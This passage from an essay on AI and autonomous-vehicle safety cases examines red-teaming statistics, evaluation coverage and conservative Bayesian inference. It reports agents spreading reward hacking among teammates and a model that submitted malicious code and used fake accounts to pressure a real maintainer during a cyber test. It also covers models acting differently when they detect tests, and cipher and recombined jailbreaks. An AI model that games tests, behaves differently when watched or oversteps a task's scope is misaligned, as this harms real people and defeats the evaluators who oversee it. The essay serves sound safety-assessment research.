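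Waymo bases its safety case on more than scenarios. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes a method that considers hazards from the vehicle's architecture (such as a failed sensor), from its driving behaviour (such as a badly judged turn) and from running the service (such as a passenger getting out into traffic). The method treats safety at launch as a prediction, which the company then compares with what happens on the road. It also includes a separate assessment of whether the safety case's arguments and evidence are credible.

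This is a better basis than a coverage score, and part of it worked in the school-bus case, where Waymo's monitoring detected the first event before any citation was issued. But other people, including schoolchildren, encountered the fault before the company corrected it. The freeway incidents recurred even though Waymo had already monitored, diagnosed and repaired the problem once. Monitoring shortens the time a missing scenario stays unknown, but it reduces harm only if the early events are mild and the repairs work.

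### Operating limits for AI models

The developer of a general-purpose AI model can restrict who uses it, for what purposes, and with what tools. These restrictions are the closest equivalent to an ODD's limits on streets and weather, and the three assumptions apply to them too.

A usage policy is a written list of permitted and forbidden purposes, similar to instructions that say where a driver may switch on a driver-assistance system. Koopman and Widen describe an investigation that linked a driving automation system to at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, 15 injuries and a death. A common theme was that the system did not enforce its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to operate in, or adequately ensure that drivers paid attention. Koopman and Widen conclude that a system designed only for limited-access highways should itself prevent drivers from using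 it on roads with cross-traffic.

For a language model, the equivalent is software that detects and blocks forbidden uses, but whether a use is forbidden often depends on the user's intentions. A security consultant testing a client's network and an attacker planning to break into it may type the same request, so no rule based on the words alone can separate them. The model cannot verify a user's stated purpose, and a patient user can divide a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. A usage policy, like the restriction "except closed lanes", is therefore harder to enforce than "no freeways".

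Limits on access instead change how much each scenario class counts in the coverage argument, without closing the list. If a developer offers a model only to hospitals it has vetted, there will be fewer malicious users and therefore fewer attempts at misuse. But hospital staff can still paste in any text, and somebody may steal an account. A developer that publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) gives up this kind of control entirely.

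Restricting a model's tools is the closest counterpart to taking vehicles off the freeway. Suppose a dental practice uses a model to handle appointments, and the surrounding software lets it only create, move or cancel calendar entries. Patients can still write anything, but the model's possible actions are nearly a closed world. However the model interprets a strange message, it cannot transfer money or delete patient records, because the software has no command for either. Engineers can therefore work through what could go wrong with the three commands it does have.

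This holds only as long as the surrounding software has no faults that the model could exploit, and it covers only harm that the model does through its tools. The model also writes replies to patients. If a patient asks about a swollen jaw and the model advises waiting a week, the calendar restriction does nothing to prevent the harm. The practice could prevent this too by limiting replies to a set of fixed sentences, but it would then have little need for a language model.

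A general-purpose model is valuable largely because it can do things its developer did not list, so each such restriction removes some of what customers pay for. There is steady pressure to add tools and users, just as Waymo has wanted to drive in more cities and on more kinds of road. If the dental practice also lets the model send emails, it adds only one command to the existing three. But an email can say anything and go to anyone, so the set of possible actions would no longer be closed, and the safety case for the calendar would not carry over.

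## Evaluation suites and red-teaming as lists of scenarios

A developer that leaves a general-purpose AI model open to many users and tools has to rely mainly on testing. If the model gives few or no harmful answers in an evaluation suite or a red-team campaign, the developer infers that it is safe enough to release. This is the same coverage argument as for the shuttle, and it depends on the same five premises.

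### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a test without failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a model is either unsafe, giving a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, or acceptable, giving one half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the unsafe model would produce it, divided by the chance that the acceptable model would. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public suite called AdvBench, it is:

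(1 − 0.001)⁵²⁰ / (1 − 0.0005)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594 / 0.771 ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result carried no information, and 0.77 is close to 1. Someone who initially put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% should now put it at about 44%.

A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts on average has a 59% chance of passing the whole suite (the numerator of the fraction). If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the exact version of the 3/*p* rule puts the true rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a service receiving a million such requests a day would give about 5,700 harmful answers.

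Even these figures assume that the 520 prompts are independent. Developers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of similar prompts and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to roughly 153 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.57% to nearly 2%.

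Readers of developers' safety reports can rarely do this calculation. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents gave the strength of the dependence between trials.

### From test prompts to real ones

The limit of 0.57% applies to prompts drawn in the same way as the 520. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in plain English but complies with every request written in a simple cipher. It would get a perfect score on a suite that contains no ciphers, but every attack would succeed if all attackers used the cipher. Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption linking the test prompts to the real ones, a clean test result places no upper limit on the failure rate on real prompts.

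Such a linking assumption can be modest, because the developer needs only a limit on how far the suite's weights are from the real ones. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the suite, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the suite, so a limit of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. But a kind of prompt that is absent from the suite breaks the assumption, whatever multiple the developer chooses. It belongs to the missing mass, and if nothing is known about how the model handles such prompts, the developer has to assume that the model always fails on them. If 2% of real prompts are of absent kinds, the limit rises to 7.7%.

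Kaur compared AdvBench and another public suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, since the suites' designers wanted to imitate attacks and most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the suites represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing suites.

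### When a failed attack counts as evidence

Red-team testers adapt each attempt to the results of the last, so they can find weaknesses that a fixed suite would miss. If they fail to break the model, the strength of that evidence depends on *q*₁, the probability that the campaign would have broken an unsafe model, and *q*₀, the probability that it would have broken an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

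Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. A campaign with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1 has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the model holds, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the system was unsafe should lower that to 10%. A fixed suite would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. If *q*₀ is 0.85 instead, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and the chance falls only to 40%. Five separate campaigns like this provide slightly less evidence than one of the first kind.

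A campaign might have a high *q*₀ because its scoring is too strict, for example if it counts any fact from a chemistry textbook as dangerous. It would then "break" nearly every model, and a rare failure to break one would mean little. Red-teamers commonly report an attack success rate, which corresponds at best to *q*₁ and leaves out *q*₀.

Testers can estimate *q*₁ by running the same campaign against a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models, but that almost none report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. Testers must also count campaigns, rather than prompts, as trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial.

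### Small changes to a prompt

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined how well one prompt represents others of its kind. The study tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The variants keep the same task but might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture.

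The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get a whole family of four prompts right, with four attempts at each, the same five models averaged 86%.

Part of this drop occurs because even a model that is right 97% of the time will sometimes make an error in 16 attempts. If errors were independent, the five models would have completed only about 60% of the families. They did better because their errors clustered on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

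The more important finding for scenario lists is that failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family, it usually failed on just one of the four prompts and answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although the reviewers had checked that all four prompts posed the same task. Test writers cannot reliably tell which prompts a model will answer equally well.

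Testing one phrasing of a dangerous request gives a developer limited evidence about the next, so testing variants adds information. For the best models, Kelly and colleagues measured correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within families of variants. With Kaur's correction, 520 prompts in families of four would then count as about 325 to 410 independent prompts.

The failure rates themselves do not apply to safety tests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had caused at least one of several models to fail, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A model might be more consistent, or less consistent, at refusing dangerous requests than at counting mugs. A developer can find out by testing several variants of each request several times.

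### Models in teams and in people's hands

More prompt variants don't help if all the prompts lack something present in real use. Many tests examine a model on its own, but companies now run teams of AI agents that read and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether they learn to cheat from one another.

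Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record showed only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it showed an accepted cheat, 94% did. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

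Suppose a developer tests agents whose teammates are all honest and measures a cheating rate of 4%. If agents can see an accepted cheat in one in ten real tasks, and cheat in 94% of those tasks, the overall rate in use will be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 94%, or 13%. Adding more programming problems with honest teammates would only make the 4% estimate more precise.

Vaid's results do not show how common such contagion is. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and started with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all the tasks were of one type. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's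 notes. Still, a list of scenarios that leaves out what other agents have done is incomplete for any model that responds this strongly to their behaviour, and a developer can find out whether its own model does so only by testing it in a team.

Tests of a model alone also leave out its users. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a person could act on it or could have done as well with a search engine. They propose experiments in which some people attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it with ordinary tools.

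### The AISI incident and models that recognise tests

Fidelity requires a model to behave in use as it does in tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran with internet access and without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's generally available models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

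In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that a model with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI said the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

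AISI had tested models for bad behaviour before, but in other situations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for sabotage of research and found no confirmed instances. AISI also tested three earlier Anthropic models in simulated scenarios, and wrote that finding out whether a model will misbehave is much harder than finding out what it can do. After testing later models, including a preview version of Mythos, AISI cautioned that it had covered only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. A model could do well in all of these tests without revealing how it would treat a stranger who maintained a piece of software.

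Mythos 5 may have taken the maintainer for part of the simulation. In August, AISI was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model mentions a simulation.

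That evidence makes the excuse unconvincing for Mythos 5. Good results raise the opposite difficulty. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The lower attack rate should carry over to real use if training explains it, but may not if awareness does.

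The error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves in what it takes to be a test, and recognises 95% of tests. In 1,000 tests, it would misbehave about once, giving a measured rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. Kaur argues that if a model follows a single policy whenever it suspects a test, that policy limits how much all the results together can reveal.

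Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In separate incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model that behaves worse when it treats a situation as simulated can do harm when the situation is real.

### Training on the test

A list of test cases also becomes less informative if developers train the model on those cases or similar ones. Similarly, if the shuttle's engineers adjusted the brakes until it passed all 400 staged cut-ins, those passes would be weak evidence of how the shuttle would handle the next one.

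*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that show the difference in older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training it directly on similar cases improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise other people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why.

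A model could therefore score well on the dilemmas whether or not its training carries over to other situations. To tell whether it does, a reviewer needs to know what the developer trained the model on and to see results from tests that played no part in the training. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep such tests under controlled access. Even these tests gradually lose their value if a developer repeatedly revises a model in response to the results.

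### Attackers choose their own prompts

An average failure rate is a reasonable measure of accidents, but an attacker can keep trying until something works and then reuse it. Suppose a model's safeguards fail against one in 100,000 randomly generated attacks, and each attempt costs one cent. On average, an attacker would spend $1,000 to find one that works. If that attack works on most requests, the rate of one in 100,000 no longer describes the risk from this attacker.

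*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, therefore measures the cost of breaking a model. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) into building blocks and wrote software that recombines them into new attacks. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking.

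| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

Unlike many red-team reports, these results show that the software used can break a poorly defended model, since it found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weaker models. Its failure against the other two is therefore good evidence that their safeguards are stronger. It is weaker evidence that those safeguards are strong enough, because nobody has measured how often the software would break a well-defended model with one subtle flaw. That rate is the *q*₁ that matters for such a model.

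The building blocks are also a list. Like an ontology of traffic, they can generate combinations that nobody has written down, but not a technique that is missing from the list. The dollar figures assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and it calls the strong results "not a certificate of safety". An attacker can also switch to the cheapest model to break, so one developer's safeguards do little to limit the harm if a similarly capable model costs $58 to break.

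### Commitments to look for unknown risks

Finding a missing class of harm requires people to search without a list, a practice called open-ended red-teaming. AI companies have promised very little of it in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks.

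Most of the companies monitor two to four kinds of risk chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no framework describes a process designed to discover new kinds of risk. The companies also scored 10% or less on using red-teaming results to revise their models of how harm might occur.

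The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers, because a paper may describe a practice that has since stopped. They also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. An unwritten practice is of limited use in a safety case, though, because a reviewer cannot check whether the developer followed it.

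Open-ended searches also take time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Software can run a fixed suite in that time, but people have less opportunity to investigate odd behavior.

Once somebody finds a new class of event, old records can show how often it has already occurred. After its July incident, AISI searched around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But AISI began that search only after its security team had noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

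### Common harms

Evaluation suites of ordinary size still provide substantial evidence about common harms, and Kaur explicitly rejects the conclusion that evaluations are worthless. If an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable one to one in 200, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. Someone who started at even odds should then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 7%, compared with 44% when both rates were ten times lower.

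The table gives Kaur's figures for how many independent prompts a developer needs to run, with no harmful answers, to support different claims. The last two rows compare an unsafe model that fails at the stated rate with one that fails half as often.

| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
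| The odds shift tenfold towards the safer model | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The size of the shift the developer needs depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the hundredfold shift. The largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so it could provide that shift for a harm rate of one in 100 but not one in 1,000.

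The linking assumption is also easier to satisfy for common harms, because a developer can draw test prompts from ordinary use. The dental practice that uses a model to handle appointments could have a dentist read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations. If none contained harmful advice, the practice could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one conversation in 1,000 does. The practice would not need a list of everything patients might ask, but the conclusion would hold only while the model and the patients stayed much the same.

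For common harms, test results can be reassuring even if the model occasionally fails. A model that fails on one prompt in 100 should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so only one harmful answer is evidence that the true rate is lower. One reproducible failure matters far more when the harm is rare and catastrophic. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, and testers can make it do so again, it has the capability, even if it passed many earlier tests.

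Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a generous limit on the size of a suite. If the harm rate is below about one in 70,000, a clean result on that many prompts cannot even double the odds in favour of the safer model. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur recommends that developers say openly that clean results cannot certify the model, and state what other evidence they rely on.

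## Conservative extrapolation from past evidence

Unlike a test suite, a system's operating record doesn't depend on engineers listing situations in advance. If the shuttle has served its route for a year, it has met situations as often as they naturally occur in traffic. But the record may be too short to establish a very low failure rate, and the shuttle may soon face conditions the record doesn't cover. Conservative extrapolation tries to deal with both problems. The assessor combines the record with other beliefs they can defend, and wherever these leave a question open, assumes the answer least favorable to the system.

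### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data, and then updates it using the data. To estimate the shuttle's failure probability per scenario this way, an assessor would normally need a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone could justify such a prior in detail, and when the record contains few or no failures, the details strongly affect the result.

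Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' target. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. They use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence in the safety claim that any of these priors gives after updating on the data.

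Suppose the claim is that the shuttle fails in no more than one scenario in a million. From design reviews and simulation, the engineers are 90% confident that it fails in no more than one in 100 million. The worst prior then has just two points. The 90% sits exactly at one in 100 million, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so help the claim. The other 10% sits just above one in a million, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. After *n* scenarios without a failure, the odds that the claim is true are:

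(0.9 / 0.1) × [(1 − 0.00000001) / (1 − 0.000001)]ⁿ

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The engineers start at 9 to 1, so the record only has to double the odds and a bit more, which takes about 755,000 clean scenarios. The 3/*p* rule asks for three million. With only 10% prior confidence in the target, the same calculation asks for 5.2 million. (The two kinds of confidence have different meanings. The 3/*p* rule limits how often an unsafe shuttle would produce such a record, while the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief that the shuttle is safe.)

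Zhao, Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. The RAND Corporation's figure of 275 million miles fell to 69 million for an assessor who was 90% confident that the vehicles were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million for one who was 10% confident.

The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, so the assessor needs other evidence to justify that belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest relying on the record of similar systems and on a simple backup system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. That evidence would not depend on any scenario list. But if the 90% comes from good results on a list of scenarios, the prior still depends on the coverage argument and all five of its premises.

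The method also never supports a claim stricter than the target, however long the clean record. A prior that is the worst case for one question may not be the worst case for another, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses it for a different question will be too optimistic.

### Carrying evidence to a new place

A company often wants to use a record from one setting to support a claim about another. Suppose its vehicles have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough for 95% confidence there, and it now wants to operate in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the vehicles, no new miles are necessary. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate that the vehicles would need about 19 million further miles without a death, and at 80% confidence about 170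 million.

The last figure is far higher than the 69 million needed for the first city because the assessor has a weaker belief about the second. The assessor believed directly that the vehicle probably met its target in the first city, but believes only that it is probably no worse in the second than in the first.

More evidence from the first city can increase the amount of new driving required. At 99% confidence, the formula requires no new driving once the record from the first city exceeds about 93 million miles, but beyond about 14 billion miles it requires some again. Zhao, Salako and colleagues call this "too good to be true". A record that long suggests that the vehicle is even safer in the first city than its target requires. The worst-case prior always pairs near-perfect safety in the first city with danger in the second, so each additional clean mile in the first city makes that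 combination more probable.

### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this reasoning to a vehicle that stays in the same city with the same software while the season changes. They object to the usual practice of either reusing old evidence in full or throwing it away. Their example has three prior beliefs:

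- With 80% confidence, the vehicle fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80% confidence, it fails in at most one in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- With 90% confidence, its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

The claim is that the vehicle fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, they report a guaranteed confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 0.899, which they say is about the same increase as adding 120 summer ones.

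These figures are probably too high. The paper omits its proof for brevity, and at least one prior that fits all three beliefs gives lower numbers:

| Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

With 200 clean summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 0.83, and adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it only to 0.85. The guaranteed confidence is the lowest that any permitted prior gives, so it can't exceed these figures. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the confidence falls to 0.76, below the 0.80 the assessor started with, for the same reason as in the two cities. The general idea still holds, since a moderate amount of winter evidence raises confidence, but under these beliefs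 it does so only slightly.

### Where "no worse" comes from

The calculation depends on the 90% belief that summer is no worse than winter, which a record of winter driving cannot provide. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues motivate this belief by counting adverse scenarios, such as those with rain, poor visibility or dense traffic in difficult light. In their example, these make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. But counting adverse scenarios requires first deciding which ones are adverse. That decision amounts to a list of scenario classes, so the argument again needs the completeness and weighting premises.

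A small omission can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the shuttle fails in one in 1,000 adverse scenarios and one in 100,000 others. Its failure rate is then about 0.00015 in winter and 0.0001 in summer, so summer looks a third safer. Now suppose that street festivals, which nobody classed as adverse, make up 0.1% of summer scenarios, and the shuttle fails in a tenth of them. They add 0.0001 to the summer failure rate, making it higher than winter's. The share of scenarios classed as adverse is still 9%, and the winter record contains no festivals.

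Many industries use some version of the "no worse than before" belief. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention transport safety's requirement that a new system be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and the US Food and Drug Administration's "substantial equivalence". Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a software update. Such a belief can be wrong, as it was when Waymo's vehicles began to pass stopped school buses after a software release in August 2025. The company presumably thought the new software was at least as safe as the old, and in most situations it may have been.

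Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues want to give the belief stronger support by measuring how much two sets of conditions differ, using the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. That method sorts scenarios by five yes-or-no factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which gives 32 categories. It adds up the absolute differences between each category's share in the test suite and its share on the road, then halves the sum. A result of 0 means the shares match exactly, and 1 means they do not overlap. The method reports this distance as a range.

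In the paper's invented example, the distance is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which the paper calls highly representative. But a distance of 0.0045 allows the failure rate on the road to exceed the rate in the suite by up to 0.0045, if the failures fall in the categories that are more common on the road. This excess could be more than four times the limit of one in 1,000 in the winter example. The distance also roughly doubles whenever the weight on the prior estimate of road conditions doubles. One would expect this pattern if the suite's own scenarios had also served as the sample of the road, and the close match would then mean little. The paper acknowledges that the suite and the road sample often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases, and leaves the problem to future work.

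As with coverage scores, a suite without debris could still get a perfect result, because none of the 32 categories is specifically for fallen crates.

### Details missing from the record

An assessor can also go wrong by using a record that lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by allowing a manoeuvre it should have stopped. Some logs record which of these errors occurred, and others record only that an error occurred.

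The distinction doesn't affect the result until the monitor makes an error, but a single error makes it matter a great deal. In one of their cases, the monitor first fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it failed needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who also knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion. The worst-case prior allows for the possibility that a good monitor would almost never make that type of error, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make it at all, no amount of further evidence is enough.

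Ignoring the type of error produces a more optimistic answer than accounting for it. Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees its result for every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but only if the evidence is described correctly. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. This works for two types of error that the assessor knows about, but if the log omits a distinction that nobody thought of, the assessor has no combinations to try.

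Salako and Muhammad also examined the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about this, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as the clean record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A long clean run could just mean that conditions have stayed easy, as with the shuttle's 10,000 scenarios, all from a single June. They add that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment.

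### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

The developer of a language model may have a few thousand test prompts and expect billions of real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will happen across the real prompts from test prompts that all appear safe. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they use each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour in question, such as giving instructions for making a poison. Two prompts may both have produced refusals, yet one might produce the instructions once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

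The forecast uses only the most dangerous prompts in the test set. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare extremes, suggests that for many distributions the following relationship is roughly a straight line when *n* is large:

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend the line to larger values of *n*. On this line, the logarithm of *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 will exceed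 about 1 in 60.

They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

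Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was much smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude. Forecasts of whether some prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

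The result is a best estimate, so it is less cautious than conservative Bayesian inference. It was too low in 34% of the main tests, and it has no margin of error, though Jones and colleagues suggest adding one. A developer who used it in a safety case would have to choose the margin, and the large errors in the tests indicate that it should be wide.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, although it does not need a list of them. This was true in the experiments because the same generator produced both sets. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage will be representative for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new applications. They also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six.

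Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the elicitation probabilities. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, collect its harmful answers, and reweight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise probabilities could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes AI agents so that forecasts of their rare failures are more reliable.

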